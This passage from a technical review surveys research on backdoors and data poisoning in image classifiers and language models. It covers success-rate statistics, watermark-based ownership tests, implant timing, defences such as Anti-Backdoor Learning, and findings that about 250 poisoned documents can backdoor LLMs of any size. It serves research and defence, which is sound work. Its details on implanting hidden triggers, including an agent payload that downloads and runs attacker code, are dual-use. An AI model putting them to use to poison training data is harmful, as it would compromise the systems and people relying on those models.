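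Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses were less severe than the planted triggers, which almost always worked. That held for these adversarially trained road-sign models, but Tao and colleagues' natural patch shows that it isn't a general rule.

### How much a number of trials can show

Even with good controls, a measured success rate is an estimate. If the trigger works on 95 of 100 test inputs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 89% to 98%. With 950 successes in 1,000 trials, the interval narrows to about 93.5% to 96.2%. A hundred trials are enough to distinguish 95% from a floor of 1%, but too few to establish that a backdoor meets TrojAI's 0.95 rule.

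After 100 trials with no hits, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of 100 misses in a row is $(1-p)^{100}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3%.

Over many tries, even a rate this small adds up. At 1% per try, the probability of at least one hit in 32 independent tries is

$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 0.275,$$

or a little over 27%. At 3% per try, which 100 misses would not exclude, it is about 62%.

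These calculations assume the tries are independent. An average rate of 1% could mean that every prompt works 1% of the time, or that one prompt in 100 always works and the rest never do. Trying the same prompt 32 times would give very different results in the two cases. Similarly, 100 frames from one video are not independent of each other.

### Tests built on deliberate backdoors

Some of the most careful statistics come from dataset ownership verification, in which the owner of a public dataset adds some examples with a secret trigger before releasing it. If a company's model later reacts to the trigger, the owner has evidence that the company trained on the data. *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (2020) set out an early version of the test.

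Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, compare each picture with a triggered copy of itself. They take $m$ pictures from outside the target class and record the probability that the model gives the target class, once without the trigger ($P_b$) and once with it ($P_w$). The statistic for a one-tailed paired t-test is

$$t = \frac{\bar{d} - \tau}{s_d/\sqrt{m}}, \qquad d = P_w - P_b,$$

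where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences, and $\tau$ is the smallest rise that the owner wants to establish.

The margin $\tau$ matters because a tiny effect can be statistically significant. Suppose the trigger raises the target probability by an average of 0.02 over 100 pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With $\tau = 0$, $t$ is 4 and the p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect) is below 0.0001. But an irrelevant sticker could easily shift the probability by 0.02. With $\tau = 0.2$, the same data provide no evidence of a backdoor.

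Comparing each input with and without the trigger matters because some inputs produce the payload more readily than others. One of Wang, Yang and colleagues' Qwen models complied with 80.8% of harmful requests with the trigger and 73.7% without it, which matches 80 and 73 out of 99. If the trigger changed seven refusals to compliance and none from compliance to refusal, a one-sided paired test gives a p-value of 0.8%. If it changed 17 refusals to compliance and 10 from compliance to refusal, the p-value is 12%. Both cases produce the same two percentages, so telling them apart requires the results for each request.

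*Did You Train on My Dataset?* (2023) instead uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases. The test's main advantage is that the differences need not follow a normal distribution. The paper's stated reason for choosing it is that it does not require independent, identically distributed observations, but the pairs still have to be independent.

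When a model returns only labels, the owner cannot compare probabilities. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) describes a Wilcoxon test for this case, with the null hypothesis that the model does not favour the target label on triggered images. *X-Mark* (2026) applies the paired approach to medical image models that return probabilities.

These tests all show that the trigger changes the model's output. Concluding that the model was trained on the owner's data also requires assuming that an independent model would not react to the trigger, and natural trojans can break that assumption. A dishonest owner could also search a finished model for a pattern that changes its output and present it as a watermark. *Forging the Unforgeable* examines whether such counterfeits are feasible. Testing the trigger on clean reference models helps rule out natural trojans, and proof that the owner chose the trigger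 before the model existed helps rule out counterfeits.

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem by choosing the payloads at random. The method is meant to detect language models that have trained on a public benchmark's questions, which would inflate their scores. Before releasing the benchmark, its makers add questions with trigger phrases such as "Trust your intuition" and label them with a preset answer (the payload), whether or not it is correct. In a demonstration with one trigger, Llama-2-7B-Chat chose the preset answer on 9.2% of these questions before training on the benchmark and on 97.5% afterwards.

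A high success rate with one trigger is weak evidence of a backdoor, because with ten answer options, a clean model's most common answer has a one in ten chance of being the preset one. The full method therefore uses several triggers, and its false-positive rate can be calculated in four steps.

1. The makers use $B$ triggers. For each, they draw a preset answer independently and at random from $K$ options.
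2. They ask the model all the questions with a given trigger and note its most frequent answer. If this is the preset answer, the backdoor counts as activated.
3. A model that never saw the benchmark cannot depend on the random draws. Whatever its favourite answer for a trigger is, the chance that the makers drew the same one is $1/K$.
4. Because the draws are independent, the number of activated backdoors in a clean model follows a binomial distribution. The chance of at least $r$ activations is

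$$P(\text{at least } r) = \sum_{i=r}^{B} \binom{B}{i}\left(\frac{1}{K}\right)^i\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{B-i}.$$

With ten options, the probability of getting at least seven activations out of eight by chance is $8 \times 0.1^7 \times 0.9 + 0.1^8$, or $7.3 \times 10^{-7}$.

The makers draw the preset answers at random, so the calculation does not assume that clean models answer at random. The result holds even if a model always chooses option A when it is unsure, or has a strong natural reaction to one of the phrases. The result fails if the preset answers leak, or if the model learned the same pairs of phrases and answers elsewhere.

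Cheng and colleagues tested five models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options. With a single trigger, two of the five clean models matched the preset answer by chance. With eight triggers, no clean model matched more than one preset answer, while the models trained on the benchmark matched seven or eight.

A model that activates few backdoors may still have been trained on the data, because training can fail to implant them. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, the payloads were fixed opening phrases, and Llama-2 activated only two of four backdoors after training on the data. A clean model would activate at least two 5.23% of the time, so the trained model would have passed even at a 5% threshold. With eight backdoors, it activated four. The published false-positive rate for that result is 5.02%, but the formula gives 0.50%, so the evidence against the model is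 stronger than the published figure suggests.

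## How many training epochs does it take to implant a backdoor?

An image classifier with a few thousand poisoned examples in its training data often learns the backdoor within one or two epochs. But published counts range from zero, when an attacker edits the weights directly, to 16, and some training runs end without a working backdoor.

### Reading the count off a training run

To find how many epochs a backdoor takes to implant, a researcher measures the attack success rate and clean accuracy on the same held-out inputs after every epoch. They also need a measurement from before the first epoch as a baseline for the success rate.

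Testers should decide in advance when a backdoor counts as implanted. Suppose the backdoor's success rate after each of six epochs is 20%, 88%, 93%, 97%, 98% and 98%. If "implanted" means a rate of at least 90%, it takes three epochs. If it means the rate has levelled off, say to within two percentage points of its final value, it takes four.

Clean accuracy can keep rising long after the backdoor works. In *RIBAC*, Phan, Shi and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in image classifiers while compressing them, in some cases to one thirty-second of their original weights. They started from clean, fully trained networks, which lost some accuracy in compression and needed further training to recover it. The backdoor's success rate was very high after a few epochs, but clean accuracy didn't stop rising until after the 60th. It therefore took about 60 epochs to get a model with the best chance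 of passing a buyer's accuracy check.

Researchers often plot the training loss on poisoned examples instead of the success rate. For a classifier, the loss on one example is usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the example's label. The loss is about 2.3 if the model gives ten classes equal probability, and near zero if it gives the label a probability near 1. The loss is easy to record, but it measures performance on images the model has trained on, whereas the success rate measures performance on new ones.

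The training loss can also fail to show whether the backdoor took hold. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant hidden tool calls in a small language model, and counts a backdoor as installed if it works at least 90% of the time. When the amount of poisoned data was near the minimum needed, the random seed (the number that fixes the order of the examples and other chance elements) determined whether a run succeeded, and the training loss did not predict which runs would fail.

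### Why models usually learn the trigger early

A classifier has to combine many features to recognise a dog, and those features vary with breed, pose and lighting. A sticker looks the same in every poisoned picture and always comes with the same label, so the classifier can predict that label from a single feature.

Wu and colleagues looked for this difference in the gradients, which give the change to each weight that a training example calls for. For each weight, they computed a signal-to-noise ratio across examples:

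$$\text{GSNR} = \frac{(\text{mean of } g)^2}{\text{variance of } g},$$

where $g$ is the gradient for that weight. A high ratio means that the examples mostly call for the same change. If ten poisoned examples each push a weight up by 1, the total push is 10. If six clean examples push it up by 1 and four push it down by 1, the total is only 2.

In Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, the ratio was much higher for poisoned examples than for clean ones, especially in early epochs. Poisoned examples also had larger gradients. The researchers suggest this is because the poisoned images come from many classes and look very different from each other, yet training pushes them all towards one label.

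Ying and Wu (2023), in *DLP*, also found that the classifier was more accurate on poisoned examples than on clean ones early in training. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with two attacks and trained in batches of 128. With these settings, an epoch has about 390 steps and an average batch contains 13 poisoned images, so the trigger influences nearly every step from the start.

### What makes the count larger or smaller

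Wu and colleagues found that a model usually learns a backdoor faster when the poisoning rate is higher. At a rate of 0.1%, the poisoned examples still had large, consistent gradients but were too few to dominate training. In CIFAR-10, 0.1% is 50 pictures, so with batches of 128, at least 341 of the 391 batches in each epoch would contain no poisoned pictures.

However, the poisoning rate alone cannot predict how many epochs are needed. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to implant a backdoor on its own but implant one reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. If every training example has both the trigger and the payload, the model can learn the payload without linking it to the trigger. Clean examples have neither, so the model can learn that the payload depends on the trigger. Adding them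 lowers the poisoning rate, but in these experiments it made the backdoor stronger.

A more conspicuous trigger also helps. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored image classifiers for 20 epochs each. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, enlarging a square trigger from 6% to 8% of the image's width and height raised one network's attack success rate from 40% to more than 90%. For another network, trained on handwritten digits, the rate was around 10% with the two smaller squares and as high as 80% with the largest. The 10% may be no more than the rate expected with ten classes and no working backdoor.

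Abad and colleagues fixed the number of epochs at 20, so their results show only how well each backdoor worked by that point. A run that scored 40% might have reached 90% with more training or stayed at 40%.

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, so a very low rate generally means more steps before the backdoor works. Learning rates are hard to compare between studies that use different optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes). Phan and colleagues used a rate of 0.0003 with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. Another study discussed below started at 0.1 with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. That rate is more than 300 times as high, but the steps were not necessarily larger by the same factor.

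Starting from a pretrained model can reduce the number of epochs needed to implant a backdoor, because the model already has features that can detect the trigger. But developers often freeze most of a pretrained network's layers and train only the last ones, which can prevent the model from learning the backdoor. When Abad and colleagues trained only the last layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, the backdoor's success rate was nearly 0%. It rose sharply when they trained all the layers of its final classification module. If the frozen layers pass on no usable information about the trigger, extra epochs will not help.

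### Anti-Backdoor Learning

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) built a defence on the fact that models learn poisoned examples quickly. They first tested how general this pattern was, using nine attacks, each poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10, and training a small image classifier on each poisoned dataset.

For all nine attacks, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones. For six of them, the loss on the poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs. The other three were SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern to pictures without changing their labels, and FC and LBA, which work on the network's internal features.

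Li and colleagues concluded that stronger attacks are learned faster. FC fits this pattern, since it was not learned within two epochs and had the lowest final success rate of the nine attacks, at 88.52%. But SIG and LBA also took longer than two epochs, and both ended above 99%, so learning speed is only a rough guide to a backdoor's final success rate.

The two-epoch figure refers to training loss, so it does not directly measure the success rate on new pictures. But the classifier had probably learned the trigger itself, because it could hardly have memorised 5,000 separate pictures in two passes while its loss on clean pictures was still well above zero.

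The defence is for someone who has to train on suspect data and does not know which examples are poisoned. It spreads four steps over 100 epochs:

1. For the first 20 epochs, train on all the data but stop the loss on each example from settling far below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the given label.
2. After epoch 20, set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. In CIFAR-10, that is 500 pictures.
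3. For the next 60 epochs, train normally on the full dataset, including the suspect examples, to recover clean accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, use a very low learning rate of 0.0001 and train the model to do worse on the 500 isolated pictures.

The first step uses a modified loss:

$$L = \text{average of } \operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5,$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on one example. When $\ell$ is 0.7, the sign is positive and training lowers the loss as usual. When $\ell$ is 0.3, the sign is negative and training pushes the loss back up. This keeps clean examples close to 0.5. According to Li and colleagues, the loss on poisoned examples falls so quickly that they escape the limit and end up at the bottom of the ranking.

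Deleting the 500 isolated pictures is not enough, because the other 4,500 poisoned pictures stay in the data. When Li and colleagues retrained a classifier without the isolated pictures, the success rate stayed at 100%. Training against the 500 works better because all the poisoned pictures share one link between trigger and label, and breaking it in some of them largely breaks it in the rest.

On CIFAR-10, the defence cut the average success rate across ten attacks from 97.73% to 7.69%. Average clean accuracy rose slightly, from 83.55% to 84.76%. The average success rate also fell from over 99% to 7.27% on a dataset of traffic signs and to 6.00% on a 12-class selection from ImageNet. When the CIFAR-10 training data contained no backdoor, the defence lowered accuracy only slightly, from 89.12% to 88.41%.

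Li and colleagues also raised the poisoning rate while still isolating only 1% of the data. Without the defence, all four attacks in the table reached a 100% success rate at poisoning rates of 10% and 50%. The table shows their success rates after the defence. Trojan uses a trigger designed to excite particular neurons, Blend mixes a random pattern into the whole picture, and Dynamic varies the trigger from picture to picture.

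| Attack | 10% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 70% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.04% | 4.98% | 5.02% |
| Trojan | 3.81% | 16.11% | 29.29% |
| Blend | 16.23% | 27.28% | 62.28% |
| Dynamic | 18.46% | 25.74% | 69.36% |

The defence clearly weakens all four backdoors at a poisoning rate of 10%, but the model still gives the attacker's label to about one in six triggered images under Blend or Dynamic.

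### Why low loss does not isolate every poisoned example

Li and colleagues argue that it does not work to train normally for a few epochs and throw out the examples with the lowest loss. First, the loss curves show only averages. Some poisoned examples still have a high loss and would stay in the data, and for the Trojan and Dynamic attacks, 50 or 100 remaining examples can be enough to implant the backdoor. Second, many clean examples also reach a low loss if training continues long enough, roughly beyond epoch 20.

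One BadNets experiment isolated the 1% of examples with the lowest loss at epoch 20 and measured what share of them were poisoned. With ordinary training, only 26% of the isolated CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from random selection. With the modified loss, the share rose to 100%. It also rose from 21% to 100% on the ImageNet subset and from 89% to 100% on the traffic signs.

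Later defences are designed to separate the two groups more cleanly. Ying and Wu argue that Li and colleagues' filter is not accurate enough and that removing the backdoor at the end of training lowers the model's accuracy. Their method selects examples by how certain the model's predictions are, and removes the backdoor before fine-tuning the model.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) also reports that some clean examples have a loss as low as the poisoned ones, although most low-loss examples are poisoned. Its method strengthens the backdoor in a helper model to make poisoned examples easier to identify, then trains a new model on the data that remains. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists other successors, including one that isolates examples in stages to reduce false positives.

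### When models learn the poisoned examples more slowly

These methods all depend on models learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones, but Wu and colleagues found exceptions. In some of their BadNets runs on CIFAR-10, the loss fell more slowly on the poisoned examples, yet the final attack success rate was high. Checking only for unusually fast learning would have missed these backdoors.

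Wu and colleagues suggest that data augmentation caused the delay. Developers often crop or flip training pictures at random to give the model more variety. Cropping can remove a small patch in the corner, which leaves a picture with the attacker's label but no trigger, and flipping moves the patch to the opposite corner. This explanation is plausible, but they did not present a run without augmentation to test it.

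Li and colleagues turned off data augmentation for their attacks because it hinders backdoors. Their nine loss curves therefore come from conditions that favour fast learning, and a model trained with augmentation may learn a backdoor more slowly. Their defence also omits augmentation until it has isolated the suspect examples.

Slow learning can make the isolation step fail completely. Wu and colleagues tested the defence against a label-consistent attack, in which the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels. All 500 isolated pictures were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none were when it was 5%. A random selection of 500 would have contained about 25 poisoned pictures at the lower rate, so the filter did worse than chance, presumably because the poisoned pictures were harder for the model to learn than many clean ones.

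Li and colleagues had reported a much better result against the same kind of attack at a poisoning rate of 1%, where the defence cut the attack's success rate from 54.39% to 0%. The two teams used different networks, and their training may have differed in other ways. Whatever the cause, someone who uses the defence on new data cannot assume that it has isolated the right examples.

Wu and colleagues also counted how often the model classified a training example correctly after one epoch and wrongly after the next. This happened less often to poisoned examples as the poisoning rate and the trigger strength increased. When there are few poisoned examples or the trigger is faint, a model can learn some of the poisoned examples and then forget them, so a high success rate after one epoch may not last.

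### Implants that take no epochs, one epoch or many

Hong and colleagues edited weights by hand, so they needed no training epochs to implant their backdoors. Clean accuracy fell by less than about three percentage points. This method leaves no training curve to inspect, so the evidence has to come from comparing the model before and after the edit.

In *Parasite*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) needed one epoch of fine-tuning to implant a backdoor in two pretrained diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The backdoor made the models produce the attacker's picture when the input image contained a hidden trigger. Training for longer barely changed the attack's success rate. In one model, it stayed above 98% while the quality of ordinary pictures got slightly worse. The clean dataset had 20,000 pictures, so one epoch was still a substantial amount of training.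 They would have had to measure the success rate within that epoch to find out when the backdoor appeared.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts both pictures and text, gave a similar result. *HalluProbe* (2026) tracks the success rate of several attacks on this model. The rate rose within the first two epochs and had levelled off by the third. The accuracy of the paper's backdoor detector followed the same curve, so testing a checkpoint from early in training can miss a backdoor that is still forming.

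Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, found a case where a backdoor took much longer to implant. They used on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on each token. The teachers refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The students started without a backdoor and trained on 1,000 clean prompts plus a small number of prompts with the trigger.

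| Teacher and student size (parameters) | Poisoning rate | Earlier success rate | Success rate at epoch 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, 3 billion | 1% | near 0% at epoch 8 | about 67% |
| 7 billion, 7 billion | 1% | rose mainly in the last two epochs | 27% |
| 3 billion, 1.5 billion | 3% | near 0% at epoch 8 | about 81% |
| 7 billion, 3 billion | 5% | near 0% at epoch 4 | about 87% |

If Luo and colleagues had stopped at epoch 8, they would have concluded that ten poisoned prompts could not implant a backdoor in the first student. The 27% for the 7-billion-parameter student is probably not final either, because the rate was still climbing. When the teacher and student differed in size and the poisoning rate was 1%, the success rate stayed near zero for all 16 epochs, but the backdoor might have appeared later.

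The delay may occur because the teacher's feedback applies directly only to tokens to which the student already assigns high probability. If the student would almost never begin a harmful answer, the teacher's feedback can rarely reinforce one. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model trains directly on the attacker's chosen answer.

Luo and colleagues checked this by measuring how much the student's likely tokens overlapped with the teacher's. For the first student in the table, the overlap grew gradually over the first eight epochs while the success rate hardly moved. Both then rose more quickly. The student was therefore already changing while its success rate was nearly flat, but the overlap alone does not prove that this change caused the later jump.

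They also limited the size of the strongest feedback signals, which made each update smaller. This delayed the backdoor in several settings with low poisoning rates. The delay supports the expectation that smaller updates mean more epochs, although limiting these signals is not the same as lowering the learning rate.

### Why there is no universal number

The amount of training in an epoch depends on the size of the dataset. For $N$ training examples, a batch size of $B$ and a poisoning rate of $r$, a run of $E$ epochs has about

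$$\frac{E N}{B} \text{ training steps} \quad\text{and}\quad E\, r N \text{ exposures to poisoned examples.}$$

An epoch count alone can be misleading because the number of poisoned examples per epoch varies, which is one reason language-model studies often count poisoned examples instead. Two epochs in Li and colleagues' experiments included 10,000 exposures to the trigger, while 16 epochs with ten poisoned prompts in Luo and colleagues' slowest successful cases included only 160. The models and training methods are too different for a fair comparison of speed.

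Batch size can determine whether the backdoor appears at all. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to summarise computer code. The trigger was a line of code that never runs. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the attack success rate on one model was over 30% with a batch size of 1 and zero with larger batches. With 10,000 training examples, a batch size of 1 gives 10,000 steps per epoch, while a batch size of 16 gives 625 and averages each poisoned example's gradient with those of 15 others. Wang, Yang and colleagues also point out that an earlier study of code models trained for a fixed ten epochs but did not give its batch size, so readers can't work out how many steps that took.

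A useful report gives the dataset size, the number and share of poisoned examples, the batch size, the optimiser and the learning rate. It also describes any data augmentation, the starting weights and any frozen layers. It should list the result for every seed, including the failures. Abad and colleagues come close to this standard. They repeated every experiment five times and published the batch sizes, optimiser, learning rate and frozen layers.

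A complete statement might read, "The success rate levelled off at epoch 3 in four of five runs and stayed below 5% for all 20 epochs in the fifth. All five runs used 500 poisoned pictures out of 50,000, batches of 128, Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, no augmentation and random starting weights."

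## Why do language-model studies count poisoned examples and not epochs?

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Training often goes through that text about once, so the epoch count is 1 whether a backdoor appears early in the run, at the end or not at all. Counting poisoned examples gives researchers a finer measure of when a backdoor appears.

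Chai and Xiong (2026) note in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that developers increasingly pretrain on the same data more than once because the stock of public human text grows too slowly. They found that a second pass over ordinary text improves a model nearly as much as fresh text would, and that further passes help less. If poisoned documents behave the same way, training twice on 250 of them would work almost as well as training once on 500. But Chai and Xiong measured general prediction error, so their result may not hold for backdoors.

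### Three ways to count one training run

Besides epochs, researchers can count exposures, which are the poisoned examples times the number of passes. Several exposures can fall in the same gradient step, so a third option is to count the steps whose batch contains any poison. With $N$ shuffled training examples, a poisoning rate of $r$, a batch size of $B$ and $E$ epochs,

$$\text{steps with poison} \approx E\,\frac{N}{B}\left[1-(1-r)^B\right].$$

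The term in square brackets is the chance that a batch contains at least one poisoned example.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model for three epochs on 10,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned:

| Batch size | Epochs | All steps | Exposures | Steps with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 30,000 | 150 | 150 |
| 32 | 3 | about 940 | 150 | about 139 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 30 | 150 | about 30 |

The epochs and exposures are the same in every row, but the largest batch puts about five poisoned examples in each step, so the model takes only a fifth as many steps on poisoned examples as it does with a batch size of 1.

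### 250 documents at every model size

Earlier studies of pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Since larger models train on more text, the attacker would need more poisoned documents for each new generation. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They repeated every run with three random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

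The trigger made a poisoned model produce gibberish. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, explains that this effect can be measured right after pretraining, whereas many others can be measured only after fine-tuning. The models continued 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger. The researchers counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity of the output by more than 50, at which point the text was noticeably worse.

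The backdoor worked at every model size when 250 poisoned documents were used, and the final rise was above 200, but it worked at no size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training tokens for the standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack was no weaker on the larger model, even though the poisoned share of its training tokens was more than 20 times smaller.

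The minimum for this backdoor probably lies between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, a range the researchers did not test. In Anthropic's plots, the perplexity of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models begins to climb after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. A run with 100 poisoned documents in total would have ended just before that. The smallest model needed about 150 to 250.

Like the average F1 in TrojAI's question-answering round, an average rise in perplexity does not show how many outputs the trigger affected. The final rises were large enough that this hardly affects the verdict, but if a rise were near the threshold, a tester would need to count the gibberish outputs.

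A plausible reason for the near-constant number of poisoned examples is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on another billion tokens of ordinary text would do little to change the model's response to it. For general damage to a model, however, the percentage of corrupted tokens is a sensible unit. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining tokens and found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly $C\varepsilon^a$, where the constants $C$ and $a$ varied with model size and training time.

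### Whether the number of steps matters too

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints (copies of the model saved throughout training). They resumed training from the checkpoint at the halfway point and added examples in which the text switches from English to German after the trigger. With this payload, they could measure the success rate directly as the share of triggered outputs that change language.

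One study varied how often batches contained poison (every batch, every second or every fifth) and the share of poisoned examples in those batches (10%, 25% or 50%). For a given share, the success rate depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and the clean batches in between made little difference.

However, the model needed more poisoned examples when they made up a larger share of the batches that contained them. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so 1,024 poisoned examples take about ten training steps when 10% of each batch is poisoned, and only two when 50% is. The researchers hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. This fits the results for the code-summary models in the previous section, where a backdoor appeared with a batch size of 1 but not with larger batches.

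Another test used fully poisoned batches, starting from checkpoints about a quarter, half and 99% of the way through Pythia's training. Four batches, or 4,096 poisoned examples, were enough for a high success rate from each checkpoint, so the amount of earlier clean training made no visible difference. In the gibberish experiment, 250 poisoned documents spread over up to 250 steps were enough. The comparison is rough because the payloads and models differ, but it shows why studies should report the batch size along with the number of poisoned examples.

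The researchers then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The three backdoors, each made by mixing in the poison differently, all started with success rates near 100%. The rates fell slowly and at different paces. One fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so a single later measurement could not have ranked them. In a separate run from the late checkpoint, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so the success rate fell about as much between clean steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

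That run also affected near-trigger accuracy, which measures how often phrases similar to the trigger leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Poisoning had lowered it somewhat, and clean training quickly brought it back to almost 100%. A tester who measured it only at the end of the poisoning would have found the backdoor less precise than it later became.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, for one epoch with a batch size of 32. The poisoned examples trained the model to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. For each of them, the researchers added an example in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed. One model, trained on 100 poisoned examples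 out of 1,000, complied with 96% of triggered requests and none of the untriggered ones, and its near-trigger accuracy was 93%.

The order of the data mattered more than its volume. When all the poisoned examples came first, the clean examples that followed eventually brought the attack's success rate close to zero. When they came last, 100 poisoned examples implanted the backdoor well but 20 did not, although 20 had been enough at the start. The researchers aren't sure why, but they suspect that the clean fine-tuning had moved the weights to a place from which the backdoor was harder to learn.

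The GPT-3.5-turbo experiments used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service with one epoch and a batch size of 1, so the number of poisoned examples equals both the number of exposures and the number of steps with poison. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the backdoor that makes the model switch to German passed an 80% success rate at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That range is 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest.

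The researchers fitted an equation to these runs. With $k$ poisoned examples among $N$,

$$\mathrm{ASR} \approx \left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^{0.9^{k}}.$$

With no poison the exponent is 1 and the rate is $2/N$, which is almost zero. Each poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.9 and so moves the rate towards 100%. Solving for $k$ gives

$$k \approx \frac{1}{\ln(1/0.9)}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(N/2)}{\ln(1/\mathrm{ASR})}\right).$$

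Going from 1,000 to 100,000 training examples adds only about five to $k$, whatever the target rate. The equation is less reliable for the total, probably because the published constants are heavily rounded. It predicts that reaching 80% takes 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the actual runs took 50 to 90.

The number of poisoned examples needed depended on the learning rate. In the 1,000-example dataset, 20 were enough at the highest learning rate, while 90 were needed at the lowest.

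### When the number of poisoned examples is not enough

Clarke and colleagues ran experiments in which adding clean data strengthened a backdoor. In one, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers. A second model, instructed to answer in German, had written these lists in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, the model answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German and none of the control prompts. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still gave 0%, so neither the number of poisoned examples nor the number of steps on them would have predicted the result.

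*SilentCall* fine-tuned models to make hidden tool calls. Its results support counting poisoned examples but suggest that clean examples need counting too. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The ratio of poisoned to clean examples then determined whether the payload appeared only with its trigger. Of the 36 working backdoors trained on no more poisoned than clean examples, 31 produced the payload on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned than clean examples.

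### Why the same backdoor can look absent and then appear

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent through post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through three such stages:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers. This took five epochs.
- In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers to the same request, so that the preferred one becomes more probable relative to the other. This took three epochs.
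- In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This took ten epochs over 200 tasks.

The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for one epoch on about 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. All the post-training data was clean. The finished agents typed commands into a terminal, and the payload was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string, and another was any file path containing a certain company's name.

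In one evaluation, the rare string was inserted at a random place in each of 1,000 harmless tasks, and the model attempted each task 32 times. A task counted as a hit if any attempt contained the payload. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the average hit rate over three seeds was 1.1% after pretraining and 16.2% after supervised fine-tuning. Models with the same training but no poison stayed at 0.0% throughout. There was only one such clean model per size, but a clean model would be very unlikely to produce the payload by chance because it includes a specific web address.

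The clean fine-tuning made the backdoor measurable but did not plant it. After pretraining, the model had not learned the chat format used in the test, and it also scored about zero on ordinary terminal tasks. A low success rate is weak evidence against a backdoor if the model also fails the normal version of the task, so a tester should measure performance on that too.

Souly and colleagues point out that a pretrained model without safety training will continue harmful text whether or not a trigger is present. Researchers therefore cannot test a backdoor that removes refusals until the model has learned to refuse.

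The 16.2% depends on giving the model 32 attempts. On a single attempt, the average rate was 3.3%. If every attempt had succeeded independently at that rate, more than half of the tasks would have had at least one success, so the successes must have clustered on certain tasks. Results also varied across seeds, from 3.9% to 26.0%, though even the lowest was above the highest result after pretraining, 2.6%.

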